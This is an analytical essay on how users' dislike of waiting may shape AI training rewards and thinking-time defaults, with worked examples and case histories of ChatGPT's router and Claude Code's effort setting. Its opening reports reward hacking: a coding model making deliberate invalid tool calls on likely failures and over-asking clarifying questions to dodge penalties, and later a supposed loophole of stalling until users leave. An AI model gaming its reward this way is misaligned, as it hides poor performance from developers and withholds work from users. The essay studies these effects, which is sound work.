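Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what its developers want. In one, Cursor initially discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Suppose Composer has a 30 percent chance of succeeding at a hard task and earning 1, and a 70 percent chance of failing and earning −1. Its expected reward is −0.4, so it does better by making an invalid call and getting no score. Training therefore led Composer to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples.

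In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It increasingly asked clarifying questions, which looked diligent, instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions, by contrast, asked fewer questions. Both changes came from quirks in how the companies scored reactions, so it would be rash to predict from first principles how users' impatience would affect a model.

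Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real users supply the feedback, because a bad result is less likely to satisfy people trying to get work done than to pass a benchmark. That seems right for broken tool calls, but it was less true of GPT-4o, whose test users liked being flattered. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a tenant has no comparable way to test advice about her lease.

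Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, and might not care whether it took 20 minutes or 30. If so, their feedback would reflect less impatience, but Cursor would also collect less feedback.

### What companies don't disclose

The table shows which signals companies have said they measure in A/B tests and which they have said they use in training.

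| Signal | Measured in A/B tests | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and emoji reactions | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI, Meta |
| Continuing the conversation | Not specified | Meta |
| Engaging repeatedly during a test | Meta | Not disclosed |
| Switching models | Not disclosed | OpenAI's router |
| Response to a suggested edit | GitHub, Cursor | Cursor |
| Latency | GitHub, Cursor | Not disclosed |

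None of these companies has reported training a model on how long users waited. Several have trained on user reactions that a wait could influence, but they haven't published whether it did. To find out, they would need to compare the ratings of similar answers that arrived at different speeds. A company with records of both waits and ratings could do this in an afternoon, and some may have done so privately.

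GitHub and OpenAI also haven't disclosed how they weigh speed against quality. GitHub tracks latency before it ships a model, but it hasn't published how many accepted suggestions it would give up to save 100 milliseconds. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it limits latency in its A/B tests, or whether it has ever rejected a better model because it was slower.

Labs also haven't said publicly how they treat answers that nobody waited for. If the tenant closes the tab after 20 seconds, the company has her question, some unfinished reasoning and a record that she left. It could discard all of this because she gave no rating, and then her leaving would have no effect on training. If it counted her leaving as a failure, as Cursor now counts broken tool calls, training would favour versions of the model that answered before she left.

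## How waiting time gets into a reward, and how to test for it

A simple model shows how far a delay must lower users' ratings before a faster but worse answer gets a higher rating than a slower, better one. The model's numbers are made up for illustration, because no company has published real ones.

### When the worse answer wins

Suppose that

chance of a thumbs-up = quality − p × seconds waited

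Quality is the chance that the user would approve of the answer if it arrived instantly, and p is how much each second of waiting lowers that chance. Suppose also that users can tell whether an answer is right. An assistant can answer questions like the tenant's in 5 seconds with 80 percent accuracy, or in 30 seconds with 88 percent accuracy.

| | Quick answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 88% |
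| Thumbs-up if p = 0.004 | 78% | 76% |
| Thumbs-up if p = 0.004 and both arrive after 30 seconds | 68% | 76% |
| Thumbs-up if p = −0.002 | 81% | 94% |

At p = 0.004, waiting lowers the quick answer's score by 2 percentage points and the thorough one's by 12, so the worse answer scores higher. If the company holds the quick answer until 30 seconds have passed, the thorough one scores higher. Apart from waiting, the thorough answer is 8 points better, and it takes 25 seconds longer, so the two tie when p is 0.08 ÷ 25, or 0.0032.

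At 50 tokens a second, a p of 0.004 comes to 0.00008 per reasoning token. No engineer chose this penalty, but it is close to the 0.0001 in the earlier example of a length penalty.

Real users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Suppose they notice only one mistake in four when they rate answers. With no wait, they would approve of 95 percent of the quick answers and 97 percent of the thorough ones. The approval gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, and the break-even p falls to 0.0008. On questions like the tenant's, even a mild dislike of waiting could therefore determine which answer gets the better ratings.

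If waiting raises ratings, as a pause of several seconds did in Tan and colleagues' study, p is negative and training favors longer thinking. It could favor too much thinking, because at p = −0.002 an extra 25 seconds raises approval by 5 points even if the model spends them repeating itself.

It is hard to estimate p reliably from ordinary logs. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), replies that took less than 10 seconds had an average rating of 4.25, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. But ratings also fell as conversations went on, from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, and slow replies may have been answers to harder questions. Either could explain some of the difference.

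A single p is also a simplification. *QoNext* (2025) found that most users tolerated a delay of 3 seconds but were clearly less satisfied at 5 and 7. On compar:IA, only the longest waits greatly reduced follow-up questions. In WildChat, where replies were much faster, Chen and colleagues found that most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. A company that measured p for waits of a few seconds couldn't assume that it held for waits of a minute.

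### Delay from the server and delay from the answer

If a busy server adds 10 seconds to every answer, approval at p = 0.004 falls to 74 percent for the quick answer and 72 percent for the thorough one, but the gap between them is still 2 points. In practice, a queue delays some answers and not others, so some good answers get bad ratings by chance, but this averages out over enough ratings.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives the same result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a basic method, REINFORCE, in which each response changes the model's weights as follows:

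update = (reward − baseline) × (the direction that makes this response more likely)

Training compares each reward with a baseline, which is roughly the reward the model usually gets for that prompt. The reward includes two penalties for waiting, p × queue time and p × the time the model spent on the response. Queue time doesn't depend on which response the model wrote, so on average its penalty gives the same weight to the training updates for all possible responses. Those updates average out to zero, because making one response more likely makes the others less likely. The penalty for time spent on the response doesn't average out, because that time depends on what the model wrote.

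Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of both results in *On Training in Imagination*. Random reward errors that average zero leave the average update correct. They make individual updates noisier, but the extra noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. An error that depends on the model's actions can add a bias to the update that more runs do not remove.

More feedback therefore corrects for busy servers but not for a penalty on thinking. Cursor's training on live sessions, for example, is noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress, according to Jackson and colleagues. Large batches would average out random queueing delays, but they would also make any penalty on thinking show up more consistently.

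Server delays can be related to who is using a model, what they ask and how it answers. Chen and colleagues found that on days when a provider was congested, its models' answers contained less reasoning text. In WildChat, congested hours had shorter messages and fewer users from the United States. If people ask harder questions at busy times, the delay is linked to the question. A baseline for each prompt would remove that link, but a company needs ratings of several responses to the same prompt to calculate one, and a live user normally sees only one response.

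In A/B tests between models, if a company runs the new model on slower hardware, users may also reject it for a delay that has nothing to do with its weights.

### Where the penalty lands

Suppose a company trains on complete production runs, including the reasoning, and uses each user's rating as the reward. If the quick and thorough runs are equally common, the average reward at p = 0.004 is 0.77. The quick run scores 0.01 above average and the thorough run 0.01 below. If waiting didn't affect ratings, the average would be 0.84, and the thorough run would score 0.04 above it.

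*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains that common training methods give every token in a run the same credit. Updating on the thorough run therefore makes all 1,500 of its reasoning tokens slightly less likely, including those in which the model found the exception on page nine. Updating on the quick run makes its tokens more likely, including the one that ended the reasoning early. Over many updates, the model would learn to stop sooner.

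If the company first trains a reward model on only the final text, the penalty for waiting falls on features of the text that are associated with longer waits. Suppose answers with a caveat take 10 seconds longer on average because the assistant did more checking before it wrote them. At p = 0.004, the extra wait lowers their approval by 4 points. If the caveat itself adds 3 points, answers with caveats still end up 1 point behind. Because the reward model's input doesn't include waiting times, it learns to score caveats lower.

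Training on that reward model would discourage caveats without necessarily saving any time. Two runs that end in the same text get the same score, however long they took, so the assistant could still spend 30 seconds checking and then leave out what it found, giving the tenant a worse answer after the same wait.

Reward models are known to make this kind of mistake. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden factor, the user's engagement, makes answers both better and longer, while people's preferences depend only on quality. Given only a rough measure of quality, the reward model gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. A statistical correction brought the weight close to zero, but it required knowing to suspect length.

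In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to varying degrees. They then tested the models on answers where the correlation ran the other way. Accuracy fell from 64.5 percent after training on uncorrelated data to 57.8 percent after training on strongly correlated data. On new answers that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop.

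If impatience gets into a reward, it may shorten reasoning that users never read more than it shortens the visible answer, because people's preference for long answers partly protects the answer but not the reasoning. On compar:IA, answers about 2.7 times as long won 13.9 percentage points more often, a much larger effect than Chen and colleagues found for waiting.

Text-only logs may not be enough to test whether waiting time affects the reward. Zhang constructs two cases that produce identical logs, even though the same action raises the expected reward in one and lowers it in the other, depending on a condition the logs don't record. Similarly, if the logs omit waiting time, a company may be unable to tell whether users dislike careful checking or only the time it takes.

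### People who leave before the answer

How a company counts users who leave without rating can decide which answer wins. Suppose 2 percent of users leave before a 5-second answer arrives and 15 percent leave before a 30-second one. Suppose also that those who stay don't mind the wait, and approve of 80 percent of the 5-second answers and 88 percent of the 30-second ones.

If the company discards the people who left, the thorough answer wins by 88 percent to 80. If it counts them as dissatisfied, the quick answer wins by 78 percent to 75. Counting them as dissatisfied has the same effect as a p of about 0.0046, and an engineer might choose to do so while cleaning data, without thinking about speed.

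Neither rule is clearly right. Discarding cases where the user left before the answer arrived makes slow answers look better than they are, while counting them as failures ignores people who solved the problem themselves or came back later to read the answer. Discarding them could also create a loophole like the one Cursor found when it threw out invalid tool calls. On a question it was likely to get wrong, a model could avoid a bad rating by thinking until the user gave up.

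People who stay often give no feedback either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer. A user copies it only if they both like it and feel like acting on it:

chance of a copy = chance of liking the answer × chance of acting if they like it

Suppose people like 88 percent of the thorough answers and 80 percent of the quick ones. They copy half of the quick answers they like, but only 40 percent of the thorough ones they like, because the wait is longer and some people have switched to another tab. Overall, they copy 40 percent of the quick answers and about 35 percent of the thorough ones.

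Wang and colleagues' method estimates how likely it is that a user liked an answer they didn't copy, and trains the reward model on those estimates instead of treating silence as disapproval. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are correct. But the estimates are based only on the text of the prompt and response, so they don't account for users copying less because they had to wait. Their experiments used datasets of ordinary ratings and simulated which users would act, so the method hasn't been tested on real users who were impatient.

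Real users give less feedback when they wait longer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two pieces of suggested code and counts a vote when they accept one. It served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes. The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion. The researchers began choosing faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They kept some randomness in the choice because slow models would otherwise rarely have been compared.

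Even the best public evidence leaves out visitors who gave up before an answer was finished. Chen and colleagues couldn't count them because the data compar:IA publishes contain only completed answers.

### Why side-by-side comparisons carry less of the signal

When a rater compares two finished answers, any wait applies equally to both. In the example, the thorough answer leads by (0.88 − p × wait) − (0.80 − p × wait), which is 0.08 whatever p is. Paid annotators, like Meta's, have even less waiting to react to.

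Speed may still have some influence if people watch the answers being produced. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that differences in generation time could affect users' attention even though the compar:IA site shows both answers together. The site's instant replays later lost votes because of their speed, which shows that two answers need to appear in the same way as well as at the same time.

Companies can mix annotators' comparisons with live ratings, which weakens any penalty on waiting. If live ratings make up a share v of the reward, the effective penalty is v × p. At p = 0.004, live ratings would need more than 80 percent of the weight for the quick answer to win. But if the extra 25 seconds improved accuracy by only 1 point, any weight above 10 percent would be enough. Annotators' comparisons can therefore preserve a large gain in quality while several small ones are lost. Annotators also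 have to notice the gain, and they will miss it if they don't read the lease to page nine.

### Randomising the delay

The most direct way to measure p is to delay finished answers at random. A company could hold some answers back for 10 or 25 seconds, release others at once, and compare ratings, departures and return visits. Because the extra delay is random, it doesn't depend on the user, the question or the answer. Tan and colleagues did this with paid participants, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend a similar slowdown experiment for websites.

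The test can be small if the effect is large. At p = 0.004, an extra 25 seconds would lower approval of the quick answer from 78 to 68 percent, and about 300 ratings per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop from 78 to 77 percent would take about 27,000 ratings per group. If only one answer in a thousand gets a rating, as with Meta's heart reactions, collecting that many would take about 27 million answers per group.

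Some users would wait needlessly, but they would get the same answer. Many other experiments are worse for users. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) explains that commercial translation services can't experiment freely because they would have to show people inferior translations.

A company can delay an answer, but it can't make the model finish thinking sooner. To learn how people would rate the thorough answer if it arrived after 5 seconds, the company would have to prepare it in advance. For common questions, it could store answers, as compar:IA did, and release them at the normal writing speed.

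A company that doesn't want to delay answers on purpose can use delays caused by congestion instead. For each answer on compar:IA, Chen and colleagues calculated how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. They then estimated the effect of waiting using only the variation in waiting time that this slowness explained, since one visitor's question barely affects how long others wait. The method assumes that congestion affects people only through the wait for the answer, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a blocked server may also have slowed the website itself.

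Measuring p shows how users react to waiting, but not whether a model has learned from their reactions. To test that, a company could collect one set of ratings at natural speeds and another with random delays long enough to break the link between waiting and content. It could then train a reward model on each set and have both score the same answers with and without a caveat. If the model trained on the natural-speed ratings scored caveats lower than the other did, waiting time would be a likely reason. This would be much cheaper than training two assistants, but it wouldn't detect a penalty on hidden reasoning. For that, the company would have to train assistants on complete runs and count their reasoning tokens.

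### Equal delays and adjusted rewards

Another approach is to compare answers only after equal delays. Copilot Arena holds the faster suggestion until the slower one is ready, partly to stop latency from affecting the choice. In the worked example, this gives the thorough answer its correct lead, 76 percent to 68 percent.

Delaying both answers equally doesn't help with missing ratings, because people may leave before either answer appears. It also can't show whether the better answer was worth the wait, so the company still has to decide how much users' time is worth.

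A company could instead keep the natural delays and add the estimated penalty back to each rating. With the correct p of 0.004, it would add 2 points to the quick answer and 12 to the thorough one, which restores the original 80 and 88 percent.

If the estimate is too high, this correction rewards delay. Suppose the company estimates p from ordinary logs and gets 0.01, because hard questions take longer and also get worse ratings. Each second of waiting then adds a net 0.006 to the reward, so 25 wasted seconds add 0.15. The estimate therefore needs to come from a randomised test. Even a correct average would overcompensate for patient users and undercompensate for impatient ones.

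Correcting for people who leave requires a different adjustment. Search engines have a similar problem, because users can't click on a result they never saw. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) describes the usual remedy, inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to observations that were less likely to be made. For example, if half of impatient users stay for a slow answer, each rating from an impatient user who stayed counts twice. This fails if the company can't tell who is impatient, or if everyone in some group leaves, because there are no ratings to give more weight to.

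Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, address a related problem. People choose which model to use, so ratings in the logs partly reflect who chose each model. Their solution is to assign models at random to a small group of users, learn how that group scores different outputs, and run every candidate model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. The large log can make the estimates more precise, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

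The method assumes that a model affects the user's score only through its output. Waiting time breaks this assumption because two models can write the same answer at different speeds. A company could treat the wait as part of the output, but it would then have to reproduce realistic waits when running the models on stored prompts.

Removing one bias from a reward can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long responses. The responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change happened when they trained it without the penalty. Adjusting a reward for delay could have similar side effects, although nobody has tested that.

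Lamparth and colleagues prove that checking a corrected reward only on existing data can't show whether the bias has gone or merely moved. They recommend also examining what a model writes after being trained on the corrected reward, and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

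### Checking correctness and waiting longer

A company can also grade answers for correctness and compare the grades with users' reactions. In the worked example, the grades would favour the thorough answer by 8 points while users favoured the quick one by 2, which would give the company a reason to investigate. Such conflicts seem to occur in practice. The health-coaching study estimated from logs that always using tools, rather than never using them, would have raised task success but lowered satisfaction in two of the three groups of users it reported. These estimates don't show that waiting for the tools lowered satisfaction.

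Like the correctness measure in OpenAI's router, grading works best on questions with known answers. It can also miss a slow decline. If a company compares each new version only with the last one and overlooks drops of less than half a point, 16 releases could erase nearly all of the thorough answer's 8-point advantage. Also comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

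Finally, experiments need to run long enough to catch lasting effects like the one Google found, as well as mistakes that users discover late. A company could ask a sample of users a month later whether the advice turned out to be right.

Long experiments are hard to run when companies replace their models every few weeks, and the results can still be unclear. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of slow answers on whether visitors to compar:IA came back within seven days.

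## Thinking time and routing changed after user feedback

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they cut their assistants' thinking time because users disliked waiting. Anthropic later reversed its main cut because users disliked the results. OpenAI also withdrew ChatGPT's router from most users, though only one unnamed source has said waiting times were the reason.

### ChatGPT's router

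When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made automatic routing the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT. Until then, people who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu with names like o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The router, which OpenAI trained partly on users' reactions, now chose for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, it based this choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

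Three days later, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, took this as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o.

The router is the most likely cause of the rise among free users, because only paying users could pick GPT-5 Thinking from the menu, though Altman's post didn't mention the router. Some of the rise among Plus subscribers probably came from people trying out a new model. Dataconomy reported that Altman expected the use of reasoning to "greatly increase over time".

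Users disliked the router from the start, for reasons that had little to do with waiting. According to the news site The Decoder, Altman said a fault in the switching made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of launch day. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi's newsletter about the launch, quotes Ethan Mollick's complaint that GPT-5 was somewhat arbitrary about which problems it treated as hard. A backlash followed within a week, as Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. On 12 August, OpenAI added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

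On 11 December 2025, OpenAI turned off automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was "to maximize choice". This is a strange description, because the change removed the automatic option and left only the manual one, which users already had.

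WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the situation told the magazine that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, based on user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It added that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

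The claim about daily users rests on that one unnamed source, but it is plausible. At the time, OpenAI was trying to raise daily use and make ChatGPT faster, and an A/B test on tens of millions of people could detect even a small effect. Suppose 7 percent of free users get a reasoning answer on a given day, and one in 50 of them stays away the next day because of the wait. The number of free users would then fall by 0.14 percent, which is large enough for such a test to detect.

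If the router did reduce OpenAI's daily users, the wait may not have been the only cause. People may have left because the router misjudged their questions, or because the reasoning model wrote in a different style. OpenAI seems to have seen style as a problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* said that choosing more effort shouldn't feel like switching to a model with a different tone. OpenAI hasn't published how it measured the drop, how large it was, or whether the people who waited got better answers.

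As a safety measure, the router also sent conversations in which someone showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. OpenAI changed this on 3 October, according to its *Model Release Notes*, although The Decoder describes the December change as the end of this protection. OpenAI judged that its newly trained fast model handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending them to the fast model so that people would get help sooner. Unlike the December change, which saved time by giving some harder questions less thought, the October change saved time by improving the fast model.

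Paying users kept automatic switching longer. OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026, then retired it on 14 September for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan, without giving a reason. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think more when they select Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

The September change doesn't necessarily mean that paying users disliked the router, since OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to combine fast answers and reasoning in a single model. By October 2026 it had largely done so for paying users, with GPT-6 Sol used at every level from Instant to Extra High, although users still have to request more thinking.

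### Shorter thinking as the default

People who had chosen the reasoning model also got less thinking by default. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a control for how long GPT-5 Thinking worked, because some of them had found it slow. It also lowered the default to a shorter level, Standard. Plus subscribers had previously been getting the level now called Extended. Pro subscribers could also choose Light, which was shorter than Standard, or Heavy, which was longer than Extended.

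OpenAI made further changes in early 2026, when the model was GPT-5.2 Thinking:

| Date | Light | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered by mistake |
| 3 February | No change | Lowered slightly | No change |
| 4 February | No change | No change | Restored |

OpenAI made the January cut because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and the February cut "based on testing". No other company has said as directly that it shortened a major assistant's thinking because users disliked waiting.

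It is unclear what OpenAI observed. Users might have rated faster answers higher, come back more often, or simply chosen the faster settings. Any of these would justify cutting thinking time if the faster answers were just as good, but none would reveal whether they were worse in ways users couldn't see, like the answer that misses the exception in the tenant's lease. OpenAI says it bases these changes on experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed, so it presumably measured quality too. But it hasn't published the results or said how many seconds it removed.

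The cuts don't prove that ChatGPT thought less in February 2026 than it had the previous summer. OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns against comparing thinking times between models. GPT-5.2 may have needed fewer tokens than GPT-5 to do the same work.

OpenAI's release notes first mentioned the January cut on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had asked for, and OpenAI hadn't told them. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that the company restored the setting after people pointed out the drop.

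OpenAI could use that mistake to study whether users can detect shallower reasoning. Those who had chosen Extended presumably cared about depth, and most didn't know about the change. If their ratings and follow-up questions stayed the same, either the lost thinking hadn't been improving their answers or they couldn't tell that the answers were worse. Grading a sample of answers from before and after the cut would help distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

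### Claude Code's month at medium effort

Anthropic explained its own change in much more detail. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program looked frozen, and that this used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less latency on most tasks, and avoided the occasional extremely long wait. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program.

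Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a selector on the screen. Most users stayed on medium, and the complaints continued. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". By late April the default was high for most models and one level higher, xhigh, for the new Opus 4.7.

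A company that looked only at which settings people used would have concluded that they were happy with medium. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, or many users may have disliked the results without connecting them to a setting. Anthropic hasn't published how many people complained or what share of them had stayed on medium.

A slight drop in average performance can also be more annoying than it sounds. Suppose medium effort does as well as high effort on 95 tasks out of 100 and fails on the other five. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would see one extra failure a day on average. The other 19 tasks might each finish a minute sooner, but the failure could take an hour to find and fix.

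Some of the complaints came instead from a bug that Anthropic introduced on 26 March, while trying to reduce the delay when people returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, so that it had less text to process, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made people use up their allowances faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored work. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

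This bug came from an attempt to save time and made answers worse, though nobody had decided to accept that tradeoff. It also makes the complaints harder to interpret. Complaints from early March can't have been about the bug, but those from the last 12 days before the reversal could have been about the bug, the lower effort or both.

On 16 April, Anthropic made a third change, this time to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic says the wordiness made the model smarter on hard problems but also produced more output tokens. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

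The episode shows that limiting visible text can reduce the quality of the work. The model may have been using the text between tool calls to plan its next step, although Anthropic hasn't said so. A company can easily miss this kind of damage, since the first set of tests didn't detect it. Shorter output also arrives sooner, but Anthropic didn't give waiting as a reason for the instruction, so the episode isn't evidence that impatience made Claude worse.

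Anthropic has since promised to test every change to these instructions more broadly, one line at a time. It will also release any change that might make the model less intelligent gradually, after a trial period. These steps should catch problems like the 3 percent drop. They would have helped less with the effort setting, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort scored slightly lower but misjudged how much users would mind.

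### Saving time or saving money

Shorter thinking also saves money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI withdrew the router partly because it expected that many free users wouldn't check which model they were using. OpenAI hadn't replied to Gizmodo's questions when the article appeared.

The savings could be large even though few people were getting reasoning answers. Suppose a fast answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoning answer takes 1,800, at the same cost per token. If 7 percent of answers use reasoning, the average answer takes 405 tokens. If 1 percent do, it takes 315, which is 22 percent cheaper. The real saving may have been smaller, because Altman's figures count people, not answers. It may also have been larger, because a reasoning model may cost more per token.

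OpenAI was short of computing power. In August 2025, Altman wrote that the company would have to make "capacity tradeoffs" between ChatGPT and its other products, and between existing users and new ones. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the Superapp* pointed out that the router could lower costs by sending people to smaller versions of each model, but that it also gave many users their first experience of reasoning. So although the router could save money compared with giving everyone a large model, turning it off could save more.

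The companies give other reasons. OpenAI told WIRED it was following users' preferences. The employee who wrote about the January cuts said they were meant to improve the product after common complaints about waiting, and that cost was not a goal. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

The people who made these statements have an interest in how the changes look, but the companies' actions provide some independent evidence. Anthropic went back to high effort, which uses more tokens, and then set an even higher level for Opus 4.7. If saving money had been its main concern, it could have kept medium, since most users were staying there anyway. OpenAI's motives are harder to infer. It withdrew the router first from the users who paid it least, as a company trying to cut costs would. But paying users may also be more willing to wait, because people with harder questions are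 more likely to subscribe.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users unlimited text chats and a "Think" button, so it was willing to spend more on them in some ways. But both features use GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest and fastest model in its family. This is consistent with OpenAI wanting people to chat as much as possible at a low cost per answer.

Thinking counts towards the usage limits of a Claude Code subscription, and Anthropic wanted medium effort to make those limits last longer. Users who lower the effort setting may be trying to save their allowance rather than time, so a company could be wrong to treat the choice as a sign of impatience.

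Cost and waiting are also physically connected, because a company short of hardware makes people queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random,

average wait = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the server is busy)

If each request takes 10 seconds and the server is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is 100 seconds. Cutting the thinking by a fifth reduces the processing time to 8 seconds and the busy share to 72 percent, and the wait falls to about 29 seconds. Real AI servers handle many requests at once, so the effect is usually smaller. But a company may only need to cut thinking to shorten waits because it hasn't bought enough hardware, and it could often buy more instead. In September 2026, OpenAI began selling faster service for GPT-6 Astra, called Ultrafast, as part of a new $500-a-month plan. Cheaper Pro plans don't include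 it.

Long waits clearly contributed to Anthropic's change of default, and almost certainly to OpenAI's cuts to thinking time. Public evidence can't show whether the router would have stayed in place if reasoning had been slow but free to provide, or fast but expensive.

### Feedback in both directions

All of these changes altered settings and instructions, not the models' weights. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default, developers who used the model through its API saw no change. OpenAI could restore Extended thinking in a day because the model could still think for that long. Withdrawing the router did not change either of the models behind it.

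These cases therefore show that users' reactions to waiting influenced the companies' decisions, not that a model learned to respond faster. Training can also shorten a model's reasoning, but a company can't undo that by changing a setting. Settings might also affect later training. If a company trains its next model on conversations from a period of low effort, the new model learns from answers produced with less reasoning. Neither company has said this happened.

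Feedback has also favoured slower models. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it said that expert reviewers consistently preferred it to o3, the same underlying model with less time to think. It recommended o3-pro for questions worth a wait of a few minutes. The reviewers were judging the quality of the answers, and may not have had to wait for them as ordinary users did.

The strongest complaints about too little thinking came from programmers, who can check their results more easily than most free ChatGPT users can. This may be why Anthropic's users forced it to reverse its cuts while OpenAI kept most of its own, although the cuts may also have differed in size.

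Companies also seem to learn about demand for speed and demand for quality in different ways. OpenAI saw demand for speed in tests and, if WIRED's source is right, in the number of daily users. Anthropic learned of the demand for quality mainly from complaints, while users' settings suggested that they were content. A company that trusts its metrics more than its complaints would be more likely to choose speed.

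### Letting users choose

One remedy is to let each person decide how long the assistant should think. ChatGPT's levels have changed names since OpenAI introduced them:

| September 2025 | June 2026 | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Removed | Pro |
| Standard | Medium | Plus and Pro |
| Extended | High | Plus and Pro |
| Heavy | Extra High | Pro |

In August 2026, OpenAI added a slider for these levels. On phones, people on paid plans can also hold down the send button to pick a model for a single message. These controls let people who know they want a careful answer get one, even when the default suits people in a hurry.

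Few people use such controls, however. When free users had to choose a reasoning model themselves, fewer than 1 percent did so on a given day. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium even after Anthropic showed them notices. The default therefore determines how much thinking most people get, and a company can't excuse a bad default by saying that users can change it.

In October 2026, OpenAI began giving some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort by default instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. These users may get more thinking, but from a different model, so they can't tell from the effort level alone whether their answers will be better.

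Controls also require people to know in advance which questions are hard. Zvi complained that even with GPT-5 he had to decide before every question whether to use Thinking, just as he had with o3. The tenant may not realize that her question about the deposit depends on an exception on page nine, and so have no reason to move the slider. ChatGPT lets people retry an answer with more thinking, but she would do that only if she suspected the first answer was wrong.

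Free users also have a narrower choice, because their Think button gives Luna more thinking time but doesn't give them access to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

The router was meant to solve this problem by spotting hard questions that users didn't know were hard. A better one might still be the best remedy for people like the tenant. It would have to judge difficulty well, and its training couldn't treat impatience as evidence that a question was easy. Users would also need to know what it had done. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, when the router chose Thinking and the reasoning was brief, ChatGPT didn't always show that it had reasoned.

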